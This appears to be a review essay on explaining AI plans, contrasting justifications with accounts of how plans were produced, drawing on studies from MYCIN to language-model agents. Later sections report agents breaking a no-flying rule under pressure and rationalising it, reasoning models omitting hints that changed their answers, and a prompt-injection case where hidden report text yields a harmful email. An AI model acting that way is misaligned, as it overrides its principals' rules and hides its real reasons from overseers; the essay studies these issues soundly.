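Some meaningless explanations are worse than none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students review 40 pictures that a simulated program had labelled "cat" or "dog". Some students saw highlights on features that people would use to tell the animals apart, such as eyes and ears. Others saw highlights on the background or vague patches of fur, and a third group saw no highlights. Within each group, the program was right either 70% or 95% of the time.

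The students then predicted whether the program would label 50 new pictures correctly. Those who had seen meaningless highlights expected significantly more mistakes than those who had seen meaningful highlights (p < 0.01) or none (p < 0.001). When asked directly, they also gave significantly lower estimates of the program's accuracy than students who had seen no highlights. Meaningful highlights didn't raise students' opinion of the program compared with no highlights.

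These meaningless highlights weren't fixed but changed with every picture, which may explain why they did harm. A highlighted patch of grass looks like a mistake, whereas a reader can't easily disagree with "This move is the most advantageous". Shymanski and colleagues similarly note that their own placebic sentences didn't contradict anything users expected.

Nourani and colleagues measured students' beliefs about the program's accuracy, and the students knew from the start what the program was for, so the result is only indirectly relevant to understanding goals. A user who loses confidence in the office robot because of an odd explanation has less reason to infer a purpose from its routes, as does the user who believed the disclaimer.

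### Explanations that people barely read

An explanation that varies with the plan helps only if people read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would drop out. In each of 15 cases, they made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final choice. Depending on their group, they saw the suggestion alone or with an explanation of the data that had influenced it, given as highlights, a bar chart or written text.

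To check whether participants were paying attention, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the explanations to pick the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers admit that they hid it too well. They had also put it in the easiest case, where the AI system agreed with every participant's first choice.

The timings from 283 participants are better evidence. People spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI system agreed with them as when it didn't. Compared with no explanation, highlights made them take 1.9 times as long, bar charts 3.2 times and written text 4 times.

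So a user who expects the robot to go left will probably skim its reason for doing so. If the screen is the true reason on only a few trips, the user could easily miss the sentence that mentions it. A varied justification would then help that user little more than a fixed one.

Text explanations may also persuade people regardless of what they say. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw text explanations switched to the AI system's answer in 77% of disagreements where it was right and they were wrong, and in 73% of disagreements where it was wrong and they were right. Spillner and colleagues didn't test the difference between these figures, but people who were weighing the content should have been harder to mislead.

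### How often to explain

Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024), in *Levels of explanation*, compared giving guidance once with giving it at every step. Sixty students steered a telepresence robot, which carries a camera and screen for a remote operator, past obstacles in a simulated clinic. Half the students had a time limit. Every student tried a single summary of the manoeuvre in advance, brief guidance at each step, and detailed guidance at each step.

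With or without the time limit, students had fewer collisions and made fewer wrong movements with either kind of step-by-step guidance than with the summary. They also trusted the robot more. Detailed steps led to fewer collisions than brief ones only when there was no time limit. All the guidance gave instructions, such as "Turn left and move forward", without reasons. The study is therefore evidence that people benefit from timely instructions, but not that they need a reason with every step.

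Kumar and colleagues also summarise an earlier search-and-rescue study by Chiou and colleagues, which compared robots that always explained, explained on request, left information for users to look up, or never explained. The best strategy was to moderate how much information the robot volunteered.

### The case for fixed wording

A stock sentence is useful on routine trips because users soon recognise it and can skip it. It also makes exceptions easier to spot. Someone who has seen the same line under thirty plans is likely to notice when it changes to "The right corridor is blocked today." If the wording changed slightly on every trip, users would have to read each version to find out whether anything important had happened.

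Shymanski and colleagues argue that some situations call for no explanation. A self-driving car that takes the same detour around roadworks every day doesn't need to justify it each time. They consider placebic explanations suitable for people who only want a quick check. A patient, for instance, may want to know that a prescription is for their illness without reading about the chemistry. But if the patient didn't already know what the prescription was for, this explanation does add information, so it isn't purely placebic. Eiband and colleagues suggest using placebic explanations as placeholders until an app has collected enough data about a new user to give a real explanation.

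The reassurance these explanations give is also their main danger. Eiband and colleagues quote a warning from the researcher Weller that a company might offer an empty explanation "as a psychological tool to soothe users". The office robot's user could read "This is the route that the planning system selected" every morning and gradually stop wondering about the screen.

A designer can keep most of the convenience without that risk by making the fixed text informative. The app could state the robot's goal and the value of the screen once, keep that statement available, and add a new sentence only when something unusual affects the route. This would work only if the statement is true and users remember it.

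### The missing comparison

None of the experiments described so far shows separate groups a plan alone, a plan with a justification and a plan with a fixed explanation, and then tests whether people know the system's goal. The chess study comes closest, with three groups that saw a bare recommendation, an empty explanation or an informative one. But everyone knew that the program was recommending the best move, and the study's test measured how well they could find such moves themselves.

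With the office robot, researchers could show all three groups the same series of routes, then move the screen to the right corridor and ask which way the robot would go. If the fixed sentence is empty, its readers have no more information than people who see only the plans, and should predict no better. Eiband and colleagues' results suggest that they might still feel more certain, so the researchers should also ask participants how confident they are. A fourth group could read a fixed sentence that truthfully states the goal. Comparing the two fixed sentences would show whether repetition or emptiness keeps people from learning the robot's goal.

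## Justifying a plan and explaining how it was produced

The office robot's stock sentence, "This is the route that the planning system selected", is a true statement about where the plan came from, but it is too general to be useful. A more specific sentence could be either a *justification*, which explains why the plan is good, or a *process explanation*, which explains what made the system output it. Users tend to ask for both with "why", so they can easily mistake one for the other.

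The table gives invented sentences for a trip on which the left corridor takes 10 steps and the right one 12.

| Sentence | Shows that the plan is good | Describes what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| "No route to Room 12 is shorter." | Yes | No |
| "The robot repeated yesterday's route." | No | Yes |
| "The search ran out of time and returned the first route it had found." | No | Yes |
| "The planner counted the steps on every route and picked the lowest total." | Yes | Yes |

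A user can walk the corridors to check that no route is shorter. To check that the robot produced its plan by reusing yesterday's route, they would need a record of what its software did or a chance to experiment on it.

An accurate process explanation may also make the behaviour look no better. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) describes a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that blocked a dropped kerb and left a student in a wheelchair stuck in the street. Its designers had programmed it to wait there until the crossing light changed. This explains why the robot was there but doesn't justify it, and the designers promised to change its map.

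### A true explanation that hardly helps

Many planners search for a plan by scoring the situations that each action would lead to. The score, called a heuristic, is a quick estimate of how far a situation is from the goal, and the planner explores the situations with the best scores first. Suppose the office robot's planner estimates that two actions would remain after taking the left corridor and three after taking the right one. If a user asks why the robot didn't go right, the answer "Because the left corridor had the better heuristic score" correctly describes what happened inside the planner.

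Magazzeni calls this kind of answer "quick (and useless)" in *Model-Based Reasoning for Explainable AI Planning as a Service*. The user doesn't learn what the score estimates or whether the screen affected it, and a robot whose only goal was speed could truthfully give the same answer. The user can't even conclude that the route is good, because a heuristic is only an estimate that may be wrong. But a programmer debugging the planner might find the score very useful.

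Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, argue that users don't need the algorithm's steps rewritten in plain language either. They think a plan can be justified by showing that it is no worse than the one the user would have chosen. Their program, like Krarup and colleagues', plans again using the user's alternative.

This kind of justification is only as good as the alternative it compares the plan with. In one example, a user wants a single truck to deliver two packages. When the program kept the start of the original plan and replanned only from the user's change onward, a second driver still walked a long way to the trucks, although he was no longer needed, and the deliveries finished after 186 units of time. When the program also replanned the steps before the change, they finished after 104. A company could therefore make its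 own plan look far better than the user's idea by showing only the slower alternative, even if every number it showed was correct.

The complaint about heuristic scores doesn't apply to all process explanations. "The planner minimised the number of steps, counting a missed screen as three" also describes what produced the route, but it answers the user's question completely because it includes the objective, whereas a heuristic score is a by-product of the search.

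### Why a good plan doesn't prove the goal

A user who reads "No route to Room 12 is shorter" will probably assume that the robot was trying to find the shortest route. The sentence doesn't establish this, for the following reason:

1. A justification shows that a plan meets a standard, such as being the shortest route.
2. A process that doesn't aim at that standard can produce a plan that meets it.
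3. So a sound justification doesn't prove that the standard is the system's goal.

Suppose one robot searches for the shortest path before every trip, while another replays a stored route without calculating anything. If the left corridor takes 10 steps and the right one takes 12, both robots go left, and the justification that the left route is shorter is true of both plans. But if builders leave a pile of boards in the left corridor, and going around them makes that route 15 steps, the searching robot will go right while the replaying robot still goes left. A user who took the justification as a statement of the goal would wrongly expect the replaying robot to go right too.

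The argument is about proof, and a true justification can still be evidence. Suppose the user considers the two kinds of robot equally likely and thinks that a stored route would have an even chance of being the shortest. Learning that the route is in fact the shortest should raise the probability of the searching robot to:

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The user learns nothing new from reading the same justification on the next trip if the corridors haven't changed, since the replaying robot would take the shortest route again. If the boards appear and the robot's plan is still the shortest, the user can rule out the replaying robot. So a justification is stronger evidence about the goal when it holds in situations that call for different plans.

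Someone chose the stored route, perhaps because it was short or because it passed the screen. The robot would follow the route whatever that person's goal was.

Users may not notice which kind of system they have. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, summarises a six-week field study by Tullio and colleagues. Coloured displays outside four managers' offices showed how interruptible each manager was, according to a statistical model. Some workers believed that the managers controlled the displays, or that the system followed a few simple rules. Only three participants came to think that it used statistics. The study was small and concerned how the system worked, not its goal, but it suggests that people may watch a system's output for weeks and still misunderstand how it is produced.

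### When the justification is also the cause

One could object that the replaying robot isn't really a planner. An optimising planner compares plans and outputs one *because* it has the lowest cost. "This plan has the lowest cost" then both justifies the plan and explains why the planner produced it, and a user who reads it learns what the planner was minimising.

The objection is right about planners that work this way if the justification includes the criterion and the model that the planner used. When the corridors are equally long and the robot is also seeking the screen, "No route is shorter" is true but leaves out the screen, which the planner used along with distance.

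A justification can also mislead users when it cites the right criterion but the planner's model of the world is wrong. Suppose the planner has an old map on which the right corridor is closed. A separate program checks the finished route against a new map, finds that the right corridor is open but two steps longer, and displays "The left corridor is shorter." This is true, and the robot's goal is speed, but the planner never compared the two corridors. A user who relied on the justification would expect the robot to switch if the left corridor became slow, but it wouldn't, because the planner's map still shows the right corridor as closed.

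A justification can use the right criterion and model and still not explain how the planner produced the plan. If the planner stops at the first valid route it finds, that route may happen to be the cheapest, but the planner would have returned it even if it weren't.

Magazzeni proposes that an explanation service should use the original planner to produce the alternative plan, and check that plan against the original model. He argues that a supervisor won't accept an explanation from a planner or model they don't already trust. The rule also helps keep the justification close to how the plan was produced, but the designer still has to display the quantity that the planner minimises.

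Arnold and colleagues go further and build the explanation from the same objectives that determine the robot's choices. They write each objective as a logical formula with a priority and a weight. The robot will never break a higher-priority objective to satisfy a lower one, however many times it must break the lower one. If two objectives *i* and *j* have the same priority, with weights wᵢ and wⱼ, the robot prefers to break *i* kᵢ times rather than *j* kⱼ times exactly when:

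kᵢ × wᵢ < kⱼ × wⱼ

For the office robot, a designer could count each extra step as breaking an objective of weight 1 and missing the screen as breaking one of weight 3. The robot would then take two extra steps to pass the screen (2 × 1 < 1 × 3) but not four. If the screen had a higher priority than speed, the robot would take a detour of any length to pass it. A user who could read the priorities and weights would know the goal, because the robot uses them to choose its plan. A language-model agent that writes its own reasons has no such list for the user to read, so only experiments can show whether those reasons match what determines its behaviour.

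### MYCIN and the rules it couldn't justify

In the 1970s, builders of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, encountered the difference between explaining how a program reached its advice and justifying that advice. MYCIN, developed at Stanford to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics, could explain its questions and conclusions by displaying its current goal and the rule it was applying. These explanations were faithful because the rules determined its advice.

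MYCIN couldn't show why a rule was correct. Mueller and colleagues cite a rule that if a patient has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. Nothing in the program represented how living there could cause a fungal infection. Its developers didn't see this as a defect at first, because printing a readable record of a program's reasoning was already an advance and they expected doctors to know the medical background. The gap became a problem when they tried to extend the rules or use them for teaching.

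William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, wrote an essay that April asking why the simple rule "if the patient is a young child, don't prescribe tetracycline" was so hard to understand. A doctor would know that this antibiotic can permanently stain developing teeth, but someone who reads only the rule can follow it correctly without knowing its purpose.

Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* later identified three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules depended on but didn't state. *Support* knowledge is what makes a rule correct, such as the facts about teeth. *Structural* knowledge concerns how the concepts in the rules are related, and *strategic* knowledge concerns how to approach a diagnosis. The rule writers had often built strategy into the order of a rule's conditions. In the San Joaquin Valley rule, the program establishes that there is an infection before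 it considers whether the infection is fungal. A process explanation can therefore report every step accurately and in order without giving the reason for that order.

### Building better arguments

Mueller and colleagues cite a ranking of fifteen abilities that doctors wanted in medical systems. Explaining decisions to doctors came first, and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. By the mid-1980s, researchers had concluded that listing the steps a program had taken wasn't enough, and two approaches to justification followed.

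One approach was to give the program more of the knowledge behind its rules. William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) was among the first systems to separate the steps leading to a recommendation from its justification, which drew on background knowledge. Its successor, the Explainable Expert System, generated both its advice and its explanations from the same high-level description of what experts know. If the program gives its advice because of that knowledge, a justification that cites the knowledge also describes part of what caused the advice.

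Wick and Thompson's REX (1992) took the other approach, using a second system to reconstruct an argument for the expert system's conclusion in a form that people could follow more easily. This gives the designer much more freedom, since the argument needn't include every detour in the original search. But users can't assume that the expert system reached its conclusion the same way. For the office robot, a reconstruction could justify the left corridor convincingly by comparing corridor lengths, whether the robot had searched for the shortest path or replayed a stored one.

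Mueller and colleagues warn that justifications can be deceptive, because they may be meant to win the user's agreement without revealing what went into a decision. Their example is an appeal to authority, the claim that a system drew on "the best physicians in the country". This claim may persuade a doctor to adopt the system without helping the doctor understand how it works.

Clancey later changed his mind about what a justification for a rule achieves. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that in the 1970s he and his colleagues thought of it as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. By 1993 he saw it as a rationale written after the fact, which helps later readers interpret why someone wrote the rule but doesn't prove that the rule is correct. On this view, readers can learn something about the rule's author from the note about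 teeth, but not whether the rule is good.

### Which explanation changed auditors' minds

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared three types of explanation in an experiment with 20 practising auditors. A simulated expert system gave the auditors six conclusions about an invented medical products company. For each one, they rated how strongly they believed it, chose an explanation to read, and rated their belief again.

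| Type | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Trace | The steps by which the system reached the conclusion |
| Justification | The causal argument or rationale behind each step |
| Strategy | The high-level goals that determined how the system used its knowledge |

Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications were the most effective at changing their attitudes. According to Mueller and colleagues, the auditors also preferred traces and justifications to strategy explanations and spent more time reading them. They were therefore least interested in the strategy explanations, which came closest to describing the system's goals. This is understandable, because an auditor who has to decide whether a conclusion is sound needs the argument for it and may not care how the program organised its work.

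The result is about persuasion. Ye and Johnson describe auditing as a field in which people can't readily verify whether a judgment is correct, so a stronger belief in the system's conclusion isn't necessarily a better one. They also wrote the system's output themselves, so there was no working program for the auditors to learn about from a trace, however plausible they found it. With 20 participants, all experienced professionals, the study is reasonable evidence that experts respond to arguments, but it provides no evidence that justifications help users identify a goal.

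More recent evidence suggests that explanations don't always increase acceptance. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked participants' eye movements as they considered an AI system's recommendations for nurses' shifts. Participants welcomed the explanations, and four linked them to greater trust and willingness to act on the advice. But the explanations didn't significantly change how often people accepted recommendations or how confident they were in their decisions. Three participants didn't notice the explanations at all.

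The eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. The researchers infer that participants used the explanation as reassurance instead of checking the plan. That is plausible, but participants may also have looked less at the plan because the explanation had already told them what they needed. For a user trying to work out a system's goal, looking less at the plan would matter in either case, because the planned actions are evidence that a misleading explanation can't change.

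### Reasons for acting and reasons in favour

Philosophers make a similar distinction about people. A *motivating reason* is the consideration that moved someone to act, and a *normative reason* is one that counts in favour of the action by some standard. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who thinks he may have a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His motivating reason is that he wants to know whether he is infected, and his choice makes sense given that aim. But he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk, so on balance the normative reasons are against donating.

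Donating blood usually helps patients, and a healthy donor might cite this as a good normative reason to donate even if they came only for the free test. A listener who took it as the donor's motive would expect them to keep donating after getting the test result. The office robot's user makes the same mistake if they infer from "the left corridor is shortest" that the robot wants to save time.

Babic and colleagues use the distinction to criticise programs that explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one to its behaviour around a single case. If a model refuses someone a loan, such a program might report how much the person's income counted in the simpler model. The simpler model matches the decision in that case, but its numbers may be different for the next applicant and don't describe how the original model works. The explanation therefore doesn't give the motivating reason people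 expect. It isn't a good normative reason either, because the program can't assess whether using income this way is fair.

The psychologist Bertram Malle draws a further distinction among the causes of behaviour. People can explain a deliberate action by citing the person's *reasons*, which are the beliefs and desires on which the person based the decision to act. They can also cite the *causal history* of those reasons, such as upbringing, personality or culture, which the person may never have thought about. "She cycles to work because she wants to get fit" gives a reason, while "because she grew up in Amsterdam" gives some of the history behind her reasons.

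Malle's categories describe how people explain human behaviour, so they apply to a robot only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. "The robot counts a missed screen as three extra steps" is closest to a reason. "The engineers copied its settings from a robot in a shopping centre" is causal history. Both help explain the route without justifying it, but only the first lets the user predict how the robot will weigh time against missing a screen in future. A designer who promises to explain how a plan was produced could keep that promise with a long, accurate history that never mentions the goal.

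### Whether a justification is enough for trust

Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. They point out that doctors and patients trust paracetamol although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. That trust comes from clinical trials, regulators and long experience.

Babic and colleagues' main comparison is with an appeal court. A judge on appeal asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and doesn't investigate what really moved them. The appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too sympathetic to the police, but that suspicion makes no legal difference. Similarly, a patient low on the waiting list for a kidney needs to know whether the ranking is morally defensible. To judge that, Babic and colleagues would look at the expected benefits and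 harms, how the outcomes fall on different groups, and whether the procedure was fair.

Arnold and colleagues take the opposite position on robots that work among people, arguing that explanations must accurately represent how the system works and what its objectives are, including the norms it follows. If a robot says it is "helping" but nothing in its design corresponds to that norm, they call the claim "crass and manipulative". They also worry that demanding justifications could encourage designers to rationalise a robot's behaviour.

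The two sides disagree partly because they want trust for different purposes. The kidney patient has to decide whether to accept or challenge one decision, while someone who shares a corridor with a robot needs to know what it will do next. Arnold and colleagues value explanations of purpose because people can apply them to other situations. For example, someone who knows that a robot is looking for a ball can infer that it would have looked in the opposite corner if the ball had been put there. They don't demand such explanations in every case. A chess program can win without explaining its moves, and they accept that predictability matters more than explanation for some shared tasks.

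But two of Babic and colleagues' own examples suggest that justifiability depends on some knowledge of the process. They imagine an otherwise fair and transparent system for allocating organs that lowers a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. They use it to show, correctly, that understanding a system can reduce trust in it, but it also shows why someone should examine how a system works. A hospital could probably defend each patient's position by pointing to medical need and the likelihood of success, and nobody who read only those defences would find out about the car. They would have to read the rule or compare the results for many patients.

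The appeal court has a similar exception. Babic and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter. A bribed judge can still write an opinion with excellent reasons, so the bribe must matter because of something the reasons don't reveal. One obvious possibility is that the judge's next decision may depend on who pays.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people affected by automated decisions need both kinds of information. They use "justification" to mean an account of the norms and values that guide a system's use, which is broader than a defence of one plan. They adopt the view that a good explanation includes a statement of the institution's goals and a record showing that it kept to them. If an organisation claims that its algorithm ignores race but a decision looks racially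 biased, the person affected should be able to trigger a review.

One of Kolářová and Schmude's examples is a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects, until a court stopped it in 2020. The sample justification lists the ethical principles that the agency itself had given. They suggest adding a second sheet on whether the system meets those principles in practice. For the office robot, the equivalent would be a statement that it aims only for speed, along with a log of the totals its planner compared on each trip, so that users could check the statement against the log.

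## Plans and reasons written by language models

Suppose the office robot runs on a language model instead of a classical planner, so there are no totals to log and no list of weights to read. Told to take the parcel to Room 12, the model writes "Load parcel. Take left corridor. Hand over at Room 12", adds "The left corridor is quicker", and issues commands to the motors. It writes the plan, the commands and the reason itself, choosing each piece of text based on the text before it. In Fouilhé and colleagues' trial, by contrast, language models only put the results of conventional algorithms into words.

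The plan can affect the commands because it is part of that earlier text. But the text also includes the instruction, the map and everything else the model has read, and the model doesn't have to give the plan priority. The stated reason doesn't bind the model either, and the model may write it before or after it acts. So a user can't assume that the robot will follow the plan or that the stated reason affected the choice of route.

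### How closely an agent is tied to its plan

Some agents work in a loop known as ReAct, short for "reason and act". The agent writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and writes its next thought, so it can drop an earlier plan at any point. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends a stricter design called plan-then-execute. One model writes the whole plan, and a separate program, the executor, carries it out step by step. If the executor is ordinary code that turns each step into a fixed command, the written plan determines which actions follow.

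Even then, the plan may not show what the actions will contain. In one of their examples, an agent plans to find a company report online, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. If an attacker has hidden malicious text in the report, the agent can follow its plan exactly and still send a harmful email. A user who had read the plan would know to expect an email, but not that it would be harmful.

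Steps can also go missing between the plan and the actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a user study of a system in which a language model turns each main step into a single action. If a step reads "Buy the euros and sell the dollars", the agent may do only one of these. The plan looks complete, and a user has no reason to expect that the agent will skip part of a step.

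### Testing a plan and testing a reason

A plan can match an agent's behaviour without influencing it. For example, a robot that always goes left may write "take left corridor" and then go left. A user can still use the plan to predict where the robot will go, but can't change the route by editing the plan, because the robot will go left whatever the user writes.

To test whether the plan has any influence, an experimenter can delete it, or change "left" to "right", and run the rest of the task again. If the robot now goes right, the plan influences its route, but if it still goes left, something else determined the route.

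A reason is faithful if the considerations it mentions are the ones that determined the choice. An experimenter can delete or edit a reason too, provided the model wrote it before acting. This won't reveal what the reason left out, however, so researchers also use a second test, in which they plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. For the office robot, they could add a note to its instructions stating that the screen's owner pays the building each time a robot passes. On some trips the robot will switch from the right corridor to the left, and a faithful reason for those trips should mention the payment:

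mention rate = (switched trips on which the reason mentions the note) / (all switched trips)

Suppose the robot goes right on 100 trips without the note, and adding the note makes it go left on 40 of them. If its stated reasons mention the payment on 12 of those 40 trips, the mention rate is 30%. The other 60 trips don't count, because the note didn't visibly change the robot's choice. Language models often choose with some randomness, so the robot might have gone left on a few of the 40 trips even without the note. An experimenter would have to repeat each trip several times to estimate how many.

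Deleting a plan can show that the plan affects behaviour, but not that it does so for the reason a reader would expect. The mention rate covers only the influences that researchers planted.

### How long a plan keeps its influence

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, used a version of the deletion test to examine the model's internals. Their agents worked in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where a typical task is to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere. Early in each task, the researchers asked the agent for a step-by-step plan, then let it finish with the plan in its history. Afterwards they replayed the same actions and results to the model without the plan or the request for it.

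Just before each action, they recorded the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents its processing at that moment. They compared the state with the plan (h_A) and the state without it (h_B) using this measure:

contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

A contrast of 0 means the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so including the plan made no difference that this measure can detect. In Llama-3.1-70B, the average contrast over 80 tasks fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. The average over 20 tasks fell similarly in a smaller model from the same family, from 0.382 to 0.068.

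Mehta and Datta explicitly reject the conclusion that the agent forgets its plan after one action. The replayed history still contains the actions and comments that the model wrote with the plan in its context. If the first of these was "go to the fridge", it already gives the model in the replay much of the plan's information. The two histories also differ in length and structure, and any extra exchange might have changed the hidden state. To isolate the effect of the plan's content, researchers would need to replace the plan with filler of the same length, or with the same steps in a shuffled order. In an exploratory run with another model, Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew during the task instead of shrinking.

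The more serious limitation for users is that the researchers discarded whatever the model wrote in the replay. They therefore measured whether the plan changed the model's internal state, but not whether the agent would have acted differently without the plan.

A separate test did measure behaviour. When a task becomes too long for a model to process at once, its software has to drop or summarise older messages. Agents with their full history completed 56.7% of 150 runs. Agents that kept only their basic instructions and four recent messages completed 22.0%, and those that also kept the plan completed 20.7%. The researchers report no significance tests, and no group lost only the plan, so the plan may still have been useful to agents that had everything else. But keeping the plan clearly didn't make up for losing the earlier observations and actions. A plan approved at the start of a long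 task may therefore not be enough to keep the agent on course.

### What reasons leave out

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested whether these models mention hints that change their answers. Researchers gave them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

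Another Anthropic study from the same year, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one. That method justifies the answer, but it doesn't match the computation the researchers traced.

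The mention rate determines how much a user can learn from a reason that doesn't mention the screen. When the corridors were equally long, a left turn put the probability of the screen goal at 0.32. If the robot then gives only speed as its reason, and a screen-seeking robot mentions the screen at rate *m* while a speed-only robot never does, the probability becomes:

P(screen | left, no mention) = 0.19 × (1 − m) / (0.19 × (1 − m) + 0.40)

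| How often a screen-seeking robot mentions the screen | Probability of the screen goal when the reason doesn't mention it |
|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 0.26 |
| 39% of the time | 0.22 |
| 90% of the time | 0.05 |

Given the rates in Anthropic's study, the user should hardly change their mind about the robot's goal if its explanation leaves out the screen. An explanation that mentions the screen is much more informative, because a robot whose only goal was speed would have no reason to mention it. The two rates come from exam-style questions and models released in early 2025, so they are only a rough guide to how a newer agent would explain its route.

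### Reasons for breaking a rule

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes tasks in which an agent must choose between the user's goal and a rule it has been told to follow. In one, the user urgently needs to be in Tokyo by 09:00, a rule forbids air travel, and the fastest train arrives five hours too late. After checking every train, the agent wrote that, given the urgency, it "must prioritize the user's arrival and book a flight as an exception".

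Under high pressure, agents followed rules less closely. GPT-4o's average rule-following score fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while the share of tasks in which it achieved the goal rose from 0.609 to 0.690. This fits the researchers' view that agents sacrifice rules to achieve their goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fit that view less well, because it achieved the goal less often even though its rule-following score fell further, from 0.692 to 0.468.

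Jiang and Tang describe the agents' reasoning as rationalisation. They had GPT-4o rate it from 0 to 5, with high scores for text that acknowledges a rule and then argues for overriding it. GPT-4o's own reasoning scored 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.4, compared with 1.6 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Jiang and Tang conclude that more capable models use their reasoning to construct better excuses. They also argue that explanations given under pressure become less informative about how the agent decided.

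The scores don't support that last claim. A high score means that the agent argued for breaking the rule, which it could do sincerely. In the Tokyo case, the agent cited the urgency in the argument it gave before booking the flight. When the researchers removed the urgent language from the same task, the agent refused to break the rule. So the urgency seems to have changed its decision, and the agent mentioned it, which is what the planted-influence test checks for. A user who read this reasoning would learn that the agent ranked arriving on time above the ban on flying.

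One example can't show that such reasoning is usually faithful. The researchers also give each model a single rationalisation score, not separate scores for low and high pressure, so the scores can't show whether the agents' explanations changed as the pressure rose.

### Whether readers can follow the reasoning

Even if a model's written reasoning influences its answer, a reader may misunderstand how. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affect later ones.

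Researchers had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school maths problems. They picked a target sentence from the reasoning, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again. If the new version had a different meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on the target. They removed randomness from the models' text generation, so any change had to come from the deletion.

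Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they read a language model's reasoning up to a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences would change the target if removed. As a hint, they could see how the changed sentence would begin. They were right 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better, and neither did those who spent longer on a question. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

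Accuracy varied widely between the models. People were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% of the time about Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. How well users can follow written reasoning may therefore depend heavily on which model wrote it.

In one of the test's questions, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model began its explanation differently when that sentence was removed. Another option was an earlier sentence that repeated the length of each sprint. It looks like the obvious source, but without it the model could still find the number in the original problem.

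So a fact that appears twice won't count as an influence, even if the model relies on it, and a remark with no facts in it can count if it affects the wording. The study is good evidence that people can't work out from the text alone which sentences affected which. It is weaker evidence about whether they would misjudge a model's goal, since the goal in every question was to solve the maths problem. A user who wants to know whether the office robot cares about the screen has a different task, but they also need to work out which considerations made a difference.

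### Judging and repairing an agent's plan

He and colleagues studied how well people judge plans when an agent is going to act on them. In their experiment, 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting alarms, booking flights and repaying credit-card debt. There were four groups:

| | Agent acts automatically | User can correct each action |
|---|---|---|
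| User accepts the agent's plan | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| User can edit the plan | Group 3 | Group 4 |

In the groups that could correct actions, the agent showed each action before carrying it out. Users could approve it, comment on it or choose a different one.

Participants also reported whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted a "yes" as well calibrated if the plan had received the top quality rating of 5, and a "no" if it hadn't. The agent's original plan was correct in three tasks and flawed in the other three, so a participant who accepted and trusted every plan would be right half the time.

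Letting people step in allowed them to repair flawed plans and fix mistakes during execution, which improved the results, but it didn't make their trust better calibrated. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Stepping in also took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks users' edits made the plan worse.

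The experiment compared editing a plan with accepting it, so it can't show what people gain from seeing a plan rather than no plan. The model was also far weaker than the best current planners, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Corrêa and colleagues tested. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes, but users who rarely find mistakes may check less carefully.

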